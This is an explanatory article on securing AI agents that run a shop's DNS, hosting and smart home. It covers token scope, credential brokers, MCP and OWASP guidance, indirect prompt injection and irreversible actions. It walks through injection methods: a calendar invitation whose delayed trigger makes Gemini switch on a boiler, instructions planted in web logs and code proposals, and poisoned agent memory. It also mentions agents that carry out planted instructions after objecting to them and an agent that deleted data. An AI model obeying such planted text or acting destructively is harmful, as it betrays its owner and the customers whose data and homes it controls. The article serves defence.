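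MCP has a procedure for adding permissions as needed, called *step-up authorization*. When a token does not cover an operation, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask for a new token that includes it. However, the Model Context Protocol specification tells the client to request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that earlier functions keep working. After *k* tasks, and with no fresh start, the token covers

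*P*ₖ = *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₖ

If an agent deletes an old storage volume on Wednesday and only needs to read the hosting logs on Thursday, its token still lets it delete volumes. Short-lived tokens do not solve this by themselves, because the client normally uses a refresh token to get a new one with the same scope. The owner has to disconnect the agent after the job, or use a client that starts again with fewer permissions.

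Consent screens have made narrow grants harder than necessary, because users usually had to accept everything an application requested or refuse it altogether. In September 2026, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026), Cloudflare began letting users untick individual permissions, and it gives MCP servers as its main reason. One MCP server may support dozens of different jobs, most of which a particular user will never want. But the application's developer decides which permissions are optional, and if the developer marks none, the user must still accept or refuse them all.

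For an open-ended request, the owner would do best to give the agent broad read access but no write access. The agent could then find out why the site is slow and propose a change, and she could grant only the permission that change needs. Read access has risks too, so she should exclude customer records and stored passwords, which an agent rarely needs to diagnose a slow page. Approving each repair would take her a few minutes, which seems reasonable for a shop, though perhaps not for a company that makes hundreds of changes a day.

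### Where the credential sits

A narrow token helps little if the agent can open a file containing a broader one. The MCP specification recommends that servers running on the owner's computer take credentials from the program's environment rather than through OAuth. In practice, the owner often pastes a key into a settings file, which an agent with access to her terminal can usually read.

Keys stored in files also leak. Hutchings and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, which counted more than 28 million secrets published in public GitHub repositories in one year. Cloudflare therefore gives its new tokens a recognisable prefix and a checksum, so that GitHub can identify real ones. If a token turns up in a public repository, Cloudflare cancels it automatically and emails the owner. This protects well against accidental publication, but it doesn't protect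 a key that stays on her laptop.

Home Assistant has two kinds of credential. An agent that connects through Home Assistant's own MCP server normally logs in with OAuth. A user can also create a *long-lived access token* on her profile page and paste it into a script or an unofficial MCP server. These tokens have traditionally been valid for ten years and carry the rights of the account that created them. If the shop owner created one as an administrator to try out a lamp script, an agent that found a copy in an old folder could still control the whole hub, regardless of which devices she had chosen to expose.

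OAuth access tokens usually expire much sooner, so a stolen copy soon stops working. Refresh tokens need more protection, and the MCP specification requires clients to keep them confidential. According to Abdelwahab, users of Railway's remote MCP server need no token on disk. That would remove the kind of file in which the PocketOS agent found its key, if the customer also deletes the old keys.

### What a credential broker prevents

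A *credential broker* is a program that holds the key on the agent's behalf. The agent sends the broker a request without a credential. The broker adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer, so the model never sees the key. A remote MCP server often works this way. Stack Overflow (2026) notes that the MCP specification doesn't cover how such a server authenticates to the service behind it, whether by password, API key or OAuth token. How secure this arrangement is therefore depends on whoever built the server.

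A broker keeps the key out of the text that the model handles, so an attacker who plants instructions cannot get the agent to email him the key or print it on a web page. For this to work, the broker must send the key only to the service it belongs to. Otherwise the agent could direct a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would deliver the key there. The broker must also run where the agent cannot read its files. Running it as a second program under the same user account on the same laptop doesn't achieve this.

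A broker does not prevent misuse. If the agent asks it to delete a database, the broker adds a real key and forwards the request. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*, meaning that someone with less authority gets it to misuse its own.

But someone who controls the broker can add rules that the service does not offer. The shop owner's broker could reject any A record that does not point to one of her own two servers, which Route 53 cannot do. That rule would block both the address with the dropped zero and the attacker's address. The protection would come from the rule, which she would have to write and keep up to date, rather than from hiding the key.

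### What the MCP specification, the NSA and OWASP ask for

Authorization is optional in MCP, so the specification's rules on it apply only to those who choose to implement it. The strictest rules concern which server a token is for. A client must name the server when it requests a token, and no other server may accept that token, so one stolen from the lamp hub's connection is useless at the DNS host. The rules on how much a token permits are only recommendations. Clients "should" request only the scopes they need, and servers "should" tell them which those are. If a server doesn't, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only basic scopes, but a careless developer may well include them all.

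In its May 2026 guidance, which makes recommendations to organisations, the NSA criticises the November 2025 version of the protocol for recommending but not requiring that tokens expire. It also warns that once a user has approved a server, the server can often gain new functions or new access to data without asking again. *P* can then grow without any change to the token.

Its remedies include denying MCP programs access to files and internal networks they do not need, limiting outgoing connections to known addresses, and logging every call with its exact parameters. It also suggests signing messages and giving them an expiry time, so that nobody can record a valid command and resend it later. A company with a security team could do all of this. The shop owner could at least run her agent under a separate user account that cannot open her files.

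In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers credentials under "Identity and Privilege Abuse". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* summarises patterns of this abuse, including an agent that hands its full access to a helper with a small job, and an agent that stores credentials which later sessions misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that "nobody offboards an agent", meaning that companies remove a departing employee's access but have no such routine for software that has finished its work.

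OWASP's list also introduces *least agency*, which Aikido, a security company, explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege because two agents with the same DNS key have equal privilege, but one that has to propose each change and wait for approval has less agency. The mail repair required a dangerous permission, so only a limit on the agent's agency would have helped. The list describes risks and has no legal force, so a registrar or hosting company can ignore it.

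### When the service does not enforce the scope

These limits work only if the service checks them. In February 2026, news spread that DJI, which makes drones and robot vacuums, had failed to do so. Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller* reports that Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer, wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and connected with his own device's security token.

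The servers accepted that token for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could see their serial numbers, battery levels and maps of the rooms they had cleaned, and in some cases live pictures and sound from inside the homes. DJI confirmed a permission fault on its servers, but its first repairs were incomplete. It fully fixed the fault only after journalists showed that the access still worked.

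Azdoufal's token was supposed to cover one vacuum, but a token's actual scope is whatever the server enforces, and here that was thousands of times larger. He could not have narrowed the token, and the other owners could not have protected their homes by managing their own tokens carefully. The coding agent caused no damage, but it helped a hobbyist do work that used to take more specialised knowledge, so more people may come across such faults.

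An owner can test some limits before relying on them. Amazon suggests trying a policy in its simulator or on a test user. With other services, the shop owner can create a harmless record outside the permitted zone, ask the agent to delete it, and check that the service blocks the deletion. She cannot test a vacuum maker's servers this way without trying to get into other people's machines.

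## Instructions planted by outsiders

Even if the shop owner's DNS host enforces every limit on her token, a stranger with no token or login may still be able to use hers by emailing her instructions, because her agent reads her email. If the agent follows them, this is indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model himself. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker using indirect injection doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent. He only has to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, a document or a database record.

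### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose the file where it would write debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his notes. He didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

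Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from Tymshare and some from the customer, and no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because customers had good reasons to write to other directories and the sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

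Hardy preferred *capabilities*. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write his notes. He could not have given it a capability for the billing file, because he didn't have one.

The shop owner's agent is in a similar position, since it holds her tokens and reads her customers' messages. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, recommends capabilities for agents too. But an agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler took only a file name from the customer, always in the same place, so a programmer could tell which input was the customer's. A language model receives the owner's request and the customer's email in one stretch of text. Host programs usually label the parts, and developers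 train models to give the user's words priority, but a trained model can still fail to do so.

A narrower credential, such as the key that can only create a record at gifts.example.com, reduces the harm a planted instruction can cause by limiting what the agent can do. The agent is just as likely to try to follow the instruction, because it still reads the same text.

### An invitation that switched on a boiler

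In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the versions of Google's Gemini assistant that the public was using. They needed only the victim's email address, and they tested the attacks on their own accounts and appliances.

Gemini worked as a group of agents. A coordinating model planned each job and passed the parts to specialised agents for the calendar, email or home devices. Google had limited what an attacker could do by hijacking one of these. Only the coordinator could start another agent, and it saw only what each agent returned, not everything the agent had read. The attack on the boiler got past both limits:

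1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini what is on his calendar.
3. The calendar agent returns the list of events, including the title, and the planted text enters the coordinator's conversation.
4. The boiler stays off, because the instructions make the action wait until the victim types an ordinary word such as "thanks".
5. The victim thanks Gemini for the list. The coordinator starts the home agent, which switches on the boiler.

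The coordinator, rather than the calendar agent, started the home agent, and it did so right after a real message from the user, as Google's rules allowed. The delay also makes the cause hard to spot, because the boiler comes on after the victim sends a polite message, and he has no reason to suspect a meeting in his calendar.

The researchers opened windows and turned on lights in the same way. They rated all 14 of their scenarios for risk before and after a set of defences.

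| Scenario | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user, abusive speech | High | Low |
| Deleting or adding events, spam, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
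| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The evidence for the 14 attacks is uneven. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They describe phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out. They show that the attacks can work but do not measure how often they do.

The researchers call the effect of the appliance attacks "minor" only in the sense that someone can easily close a window or switch off a boiler, and that a boiler left running costs less than 100 dollars. Their overall rating combines the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy) with likelihood. They rate the window attack as critical because somebody could photograph the resident at home, and rate the danger of a burglar climbing in one step lower, as "severe". The attacks are also easy to reverse only if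 someone is at home, and the researchers acknowledge that a user who is away might not notice for days.

The researchers estimated the ratings in the last column without repeating the attacks. They assumed that a developer had adopted several defences they propose, such as asking the user before acting on outside data, and judged how hard an attack would then be. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. Without defences, the scores they describe average 2.5, which counts as "very likely". With defences, they average about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any score, for instance if an attacker needed weeks to prepare instead of months, would raise the rating for the windows from medium to high.

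Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. It says that before the paper came out, it added confirmations for sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links, added classifiers that look for planted instructions, and reran the original attacks with many variations. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working on its product.

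An invitation from a stranger also has to get into the calendar. Users can choose to show all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those they have replied to. Limiting invitations to known senders does not stop a colleague or a former partner, and the researchers point out that such people may have the strongest motives.

Newer models are far better at resisting planted text, and Google does not let outside agents unlock doors through Home MCP. But an owner can now connect another company's agent to her home and calendar, and Google's filters in Gemini presumably do not screen what that agent reads. The program she chose determines whether the agent asks her before turning on a heater.

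### Where outsiders can write

The calendar is one of many places where a stranger's text can reach an agent with administrative access.

| Place | Who can write there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations, emails, shared files | Anyone who knows the owner's address | Working attacks on Gemini |
| Web pages | Anyone with a website | Working attacks, and planted text on the public web |
| Proposed changes to a website's code | Often anyone with an account on the code-hosting site | Working attacks on coding agents |
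| Messages and reviews that a tool returns | Customers | Successful attacks in simulations |
| Speech and screens near a microphone or camera | Broadcasters, visitors | A few acted scenes |
| Site comments, support tickets | Visitors and customers | Plausible |
| Web server logs | Anyone who opens the site | Plausible |
| DNS TXT records | The owner of any domain the agent looks up | Plausible |
| Domain registration data | Whoever registers a domain | Plausible |
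| Device names | Members of the household, guests, manufacturers | Plausible |

"Plausible" means that the route follows from how agents read data. Someone may well have demonstrated some of these too.

Outsiders can plant instructions in web logs, which agents read to find faults. When the shop owner types "the site is slow, have a look", her agent will probably open the log of recent visits. Each line usually includes the address the visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor can set both to almost anything. A stranger could therefore leave text for her agent by loading one page, without an account or an email address. If the text looked like advice on repairing the site, it would also fit the agent's task.

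Planted instructions already exist outside laboratories. According to Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026), Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. The search found jokes, attempts to get assistants to recommend a site, and a smaller number of instructions to leak a user's data or delete files. Most were crude and looked like individuals' experiments. The malicious ones increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. The archive omits pages behind a login, including most social media.

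Code is a more immediate concern for anyone whose website goes live automatically from a shared repository. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee. He targeted coding agents in three vendors' own repositories, with the vendors' default or recommended settings. Text in a proposed change led Anthropic's agent to reveal secrets. Meged calls the injection "just the delivery mechanism". The program around the model approved a command because it looked harmless, then published the output by default, and the combination exposed the secrets.

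Planted text can also outlast the conversation in which an agent reads it. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026) describes research in which an email left false instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The agent could still act on them weeks later, even if the owner deleted the email the same day.

### Commands from the television

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the risk that a smart-home agent that watches and listens through cameras and microphones will mistake a line on television, text on a screen or an overheard conversation for a command. An attacker could arrange this, but it can also happen by chance.

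The researchers acted out 19 scenes in a home and scored 17 of them. In each, the agent could carry out an action, block it or ask the user. Acting was the right answer in only three scenes, two with clear commands and one with a real fall that called for an emergency alert. The other 14 included people talking to each other and a yoga pose that looked like a fall. Only three scenes had a television or screen that seemed to give a command.

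| Set-up | Wrong actions (of 14) | Right actions (of 3) | Questions to the user (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Model that sees video | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same with a transcript of speech | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that sees and hears | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Several models with specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first row is an assumption about how a simple detector would respond to a wake word or a fall-like pose; the researchers did not run one. They also did not compare attacks with and without a defence, so their study cannot show how well any of these set-ups protects against injection.

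The test shows how misleading a safety score can be. An agent that never acts is right in 14 of the 17 scenes (82 percent), and the specialist models got exactly this score by blocking everything, including the alert for the real fall. The model that could see and hear looked cautious because it kept asking questions, but it changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers repeated the test.

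Zhang and colleagues suggest sending each decision to whichever suits it better, the detectors or the video model. A perfect choice every time would have got 16 of the 17 scenes right. They have not built the component that would choose, and 17 scenes are too few to predict how well it would do in an ordinary house.

### How often planted instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives much better numbers, from a contest with 40,000 dollars in prizes. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. The simulated tasks included home automation, and in one published example the attacker wanted the agent to open a garage door. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a final answer that concealed it.

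The contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange because contestants, unlike a typical real attacker, could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But contestants succeeded against even Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, which may matter more than the average to an attacker who can keep trying.

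Developers now publish success rates for repeated prompt injection attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July system card. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the figures come from a test of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a screen. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the newest figures, from Gray Swan's public tracker of December 2026.

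| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| The same with extra safeguards | not given | 57.1% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model | not given | 94.3% within 15 |

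The tests differ, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two rows means nothing, but the difference between 2 and 94 percent matters to an owner choosing a model for her agent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 64.7 percent on the tracker. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes, although it also does private work for the laboratories. It is mildly reassuring that the model with the worst result here was made by Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner on 12 of the tracker's other tests.

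Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. At 3.1 percent per attempt, about 38 percent of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed within 15 attempts, but the measured rate is 20 percent. At 17.8 percent per attempt, practically every attack on Opus 4.6 would succeed within 200 attempts, but about a fifth failed. Some situations are apparently much easier to exploit than others, and in the hard ones an attacker gains little by sending the shop owner another 50 emails.

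Results also depend on where the agent works. Opus 4.6, which did poorly when operating a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. VentureBeat reports that the later Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. The higher failure rate may reflect a harder test more than a worse model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 resists attacks typed into a chat better than those that arrive through tools. Attacks on an agent with a DNS token would arrive through tools.

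Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on, and failed on 3.7 percent without them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible solution, but also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Resisting every attack in a fixed set of scenarios is good evidence about those scenarios, but weaker evidence about new attacks.

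### Filters, and attackers who adapt

The most common defences try to make the model notice planted instructions, or add a filter to detect them before they reach the model. *IterInject* (2026) reports results for four defences on a DeepSeek model against a standard set of attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Mark where outside text begins and ends | 15.3% |
| Repeat the user's request after the outside text | 12.7% |
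| Scan outside text with a detector | 3.3% |
| Remove tools the request does not need | 0.4% |

These attacks used standard texts, which a real attacker can rewrite. *IterInject* is a program that revises planted text after seeing how the agent responds. With no defence in place, its revisions raised the success rate on the same model from 32.9 to 47.8 percent. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), adding just one element to the simplest attack raised its success rate against Qwen3-235B from 3.1 to 22.6 percent. In the same study, defences based on extra prompts gave uneven protection.

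According to Dziemian and colleagues, attackers who adapted their methods easily bypassed defences against which attacks had a reported success rate of zero. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent with an attack success rate of 0.00 percent in a commissioned test and roughly 60 to 80 percent in a researcher's small, targeted test. Meged went through the same process as an attacker. Anthropic repaired each fault he reported, and he learned from each repair where the new boundary was and so where to look next.

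Planted instructions are harder to filter than spam or abuse. An owner may want her agent to act on a supplier's email that says "please use our new address from Monday", but a fraudulent email could have the same wording. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models in more than 41,000 runs, finds that classifiers made for chat safety do poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. Firmer instructions to the model were the most effective single defence tested, but their effect on ordinary work varied by model. Agents also rarely refused openly, so an owner whose agent resists an attack may never learn of it.

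*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) finds that several defences made agents easier to hijack, because the material they added distracted the agents. Some agents in that study objected to the planted instruction and then carried it out anyway.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

The most effective defence in the *IterInject* table restricts the agent's tools rather than judging the outside text. Before reading anything else, the model uses the user's request to choose the tools it needs, and the rest become unavailable. If the shop owner asks for a summary of her email, the agent has no tool for changing DNS records when it reaches the planted instruction. But if she asks it to repair a mail record, it keeps that tool, and an attacker could exploit it through a planted instruction.

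CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the separation further. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. Suppose the owner writes, "Find the hosting company's email about our new server and update the shop's address":

1. A planning model sees her sentence and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the network address and changes the address record.
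2. A reading model extracts the address from the email. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before it changes the record, it checks a rule about which sources may supply that value.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to redirect the shop's mail, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step and the reading model cannot add one. This design resembles Hardy's remedy in that an email's sender gives the agent no authority. It also fits the formal account in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, where Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate freedom from such attacks to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input not influence trusted operations.

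The email still influences the address, though nothing else. If a fraudster forges the hosting company's message, the plan runs as written and sends the shop's visitors to his server. The rule in step 3 is the only safeguard against this, and somebody has to write it. It could, for example, accept just the owner's known servers.

This design is least suited to jobs that nobody can plan in advance. For a request like "the site is slow, have a look", the next step depends on what is in the log. A planning model without access to the log has to prepare for every likely cause or give up. Letting it read the log and plan again exposes the model that chooses the actions to text written by strangers. An agent built this way is therefore likely to handle routine changes well and open-ended repairs badly, although people often connect an agent to a hosting account for the repairs. The design also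 requires more model calls, and more questions to the owner whenever no rule covers a value.

Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, asks less of the software. It lists three properties of an agent and says that it should have at most two of them in any session without a person supervising:

- it processes text that outsiders can write;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

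Vedomosti describes a related idea, the "lethal triad" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The triad explains leaks well but would miss an attack that switches on the boiler, since the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. Meta's third property includes that attack because it covers any change.

The shop owner's agent has all three properties, since it reads customers' emails, can open the order database and can rewrite her DNS records. She could split it into two agents. One would read the mail and draft replies, but it could not send them and would have no tokens for the domain or the server. The other would hold those tokens and work only from what she types. Instructions planted in an email could then spoil a draft but not redirect her domain.

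The split works only if the first agent cannot pass text directly to the second. If it sends a summary of a customer's complaint, planted instructions can pass along with it, as they did from Gemini's calendar agent to its coordinator. The owner has to read the complaint and write the request herself, which takes a minute or two per job and removes some of the convenience she wanted.

The slow website fits the rule least well, because the log contains strangers' text, the hosting account is sensitive and a repair changes the account. If she starts with a read-only diagnosis, the rule also requires that the diagnosing agent be unable to send data out. She would then start a fresh session for the repair and type in only the change she wants, which keeps the log out of the session that can alter her server. But if she pastes in the first agent's advice without understanding it, she brings the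 stranger's text into that session herself.

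## Irreversible actions

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo, even if someone can restore the setting that caused them. Suppose an agent mistakenly points the shop's mail record at a stranger's server for an hour. The owner can restore the old value in seconds, but the stranger keeps any mail he received.

*POLAR* (2026) describes software that rejects tool calls that are too hard to reverse. It quotes the definition from classical AI planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on what the "state" includes. The mail change is reversible if the state is only the list of DNS records, but not if it also includes what the stranger has read.

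The question "Can it be undone?" combines three questions: whether someone can restore the setting, whether someone can undo the effects, and whether someone will notice in time.

Whether the owner can undo an action, whether she can repair its effects and how soon she will notice it are separate questions. If the agent publishes a password in a TXT record, she can delete the record but can't delete the copies other people have made. If the agent deletes a rented server and the host gives its address to another customer, she can't get that server back, but she can install the same website on a new one and point the domain there, and her customers will notice nothing. If the agent switches off the domain's automatic renewal, she can restore the setting with one click and has lost nothing yet, but months may pass before she finds out.

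Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration in *Can You Undo It?* Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. These conditions cover the setting and its effects, but not whether anyone notices the change.

| Action | Can someone restore the setting? | Can anyone undo the effects? | Will someone notice in time? |
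|---|---|---|---|
| Lights switched on | Yes | Yes, apart from a little electricity | It hardly matters |
| Heating off in a hard frost | Yes | Not after the pipes burst | Only if someone is home or an alarm reports the cold |
| Front door unlocked | Yes | Not if somebody came in | Perhaps, if the lock sends alerts |
| Camera history deleted | Only if the service keeps a copy | No, without a copy | Often only when someone needs the footage |
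| Mail record changed | Yes | Late mail may arrive, but a stranger cannot unread a letter | Within hours if mail bounces, perhaps never if he forwards it |
| Nameservers changed | Yes, but wrong answers can linger for two days | Outages end, but misdirected mail and certificates remain | Soon if the site fails, later if the new servers copy the old records |
| Domain bought | Seldom with a refund | The loss is the price | On the next bill |
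| Domain left to expire | Yes, for some weeks | Not once somebody else owns it | Only if the reminders reach her |
| Storage deleted | Within an undo window, or from a backup | Up to the date of the last copy | At once for a live shop, late for an archive |
| Secret published | Yes, by deleting the text | She can replace a key, but not a customer's address | Thieves may find it before she does |

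The two rows on domains depend on ICANN's rules for .com and other generic names. A registrar that deletes a new registration within five days gets the registry's fee back, but it does not have to refund the customer, and Cloudflare doesn't. ICANN also limits how many of these refunds a registrar can claim, because speculators once used them to try out names in bulk.

The holder can usually recover an expired name for longer. The registrar must send reminders about a month and about a week before expiry, and another within five days afterwards. It can keep the name for up to 45 days after expiry. Many registrars let the holder renew during this time, though some auction the name before it ends. If the registrar deletes the name, the registry holds it for another 30 days, and the holder can still recover it, often for a much higher fee. Five days after that period ends, anyone can register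 the name.

Registrars must also disable the domain before they delete it, normally for at least eight days, so an owner who missed the reminders sees her website fail. Her email at that domain fails too, which is another reason to give the registrar an email address at a different domain.

### A certificate that outlives the correction

If a wrong DNS record sends example.com's visitors to an attacker's server for ten minutes, the attacker can use that time to prove control of the name to a certificate authority and get a certificate. The certificate remains valid after the owner corrects the record.

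The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, limits certificates issued since 15 March 2026 to 200 days. The attacker's certificate could therefore last until mid-June 2027. The limit for new certificates falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt's standard certificates last 90 days, but the attacker can choose an authority that issues longer ones.

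A certificate authority can also reuse a successful check of domain control, currently for up to 200 days, so the attacker might obtain another certificate after the correction. A CAA record that names only the owner's certificate authority would prevent this, unless the attacker used the same authority.

If an attacker obtains a certificate for a domain, the domain's owner can find it in public logs, where certificate authorities record nearly every certificate they issue for websites, and ask the issuing authority to revoke it. The ACME protocol lets the owner do this without the attacker's key by proving that she now controls the domain. The CA/Browser Forum's rules give the authority between 24 hours and five days to revoke the certificate, depending on the reason.

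Revoking a certificate protects visitors only if their software checks for revocation. Firefox downloads a compressed list of revoked certificates, Chrome's list covers only a selection, and many other programs don't check at all.

Correcting the record removes most of the danger, because the attacker has to divert visitors again to use the certificate. But if another mistake sends visitors to his server before the certificate expires, he can immediately impersonate the shop without triggering a browser warning.

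In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) use the term *phantom compensation* for cases where someone reverses an action after an outsider has responded to it, and the response remains in effect. In their example, a supplier acts on an offer that the buyer then withdraws. They conclude that the only enforceable protection is to control whether and when outsiders can see the action. That is hard with DNS, since its purpose is to publish records.

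### Data that someone has read

Revoking the agent's token does not erase the data the agent has already read. If it has read the shop's customer table, the owner can delete the conversation and ask the model provider to delete its copy, but she cannot check where else the data has gone.

After a leak, the owner can make some of the data useless by changing passwords and door codes. Other data is useful only briefly, such as the fact that the family is away until Sunday. But the owner cannot change a customer's home address or medical history, so that data can still be misused long after the leak.

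A leak can still be prevented while only the agent has read the data. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for doing this on recordings of earlier agent runs. Once an agent has read any data, the rule treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify the harmful call, the rule would have held all 29 calls for approval, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

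All 11 of the rule's extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because an agent can put stolen data in the web address it requests. But the recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody reran the agents with the rule in place, so the results show which calls the rule would have caught but not how much harm it would prevent.

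### How services make actions reversible

Many actions are reversible only because a service keeps something it could have thrown away, or waits before it acts.

*Delayed deletion* keeps data for some time after a delete command. It protects against a mistaken deletion that somebody notices during the *undo window*, the time in which the service can still cancel or restore the change. If it takes *D* hours for someone to notice, *R* hours to get the data restored, and the window lasts *W* hours, the owner is safe only if

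*D* + *R* ≤ *W*

If an agent deletes an archive at 8 p.m. on Friday and the owner next looks at 8 a.m. on Monday, *D* is 60 hours, too long for a 48-hour window like Railway's. The agent may also use up part of the window itself, since Abdelwahab says an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to repair it.

Keeping deleted data recoverable for longer takes more storage and can conflict with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased without undue delay, and a business normally has a month to respond to a request. A recovery window of a few days fits within that limit, but keeping every deleted record indefinitely does not. The British regulator accepts that data may stay in a backup until the business overwrites it on schedule, provided nobody uses it in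 the meantime. Restoring an old backup also restores the data of customers who have since asked for deletion, so the owner needs a record of their requests to delete it again.

*Versioned configuration* stores earlier versions of a set of settings, so the owner can recover a value that the agent has overwritten and nobody remembers. However, old versions may contain passwords, and restoring a whole version can erase good changes made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the entire old file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A program that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, and made no change when they were on the same line. If a bookkeeper adds a DNS record an hour after the agent breaks the mail record, the owner should therefore restore only the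 mail record.

*Staged changes* take effect only when someone applies them. The service collects them and displays a *diff*, a comparison of the old and new settings:

```diff
- example.com.   A    203.0.113.20
+ example.com.   A    198.51.100.7
- example.com.   MX   10 mail.example.net.
```

The minus signs mark lines that will be deleted, and the plus sign marks the new one. This diff would show the owner that a website move was also about to delete her mail record. She would notice that the new address was missing a zero only if she compared it with the correct one. Staging takes time, and people may skim a long diff. It also works only if every way of making changes uses it. Abdelwahab says that Railway's dashboard stages changes and that Railway's own agent stages all destructive operations, but the agent at PocketOS used an interface that applied changes immediately.

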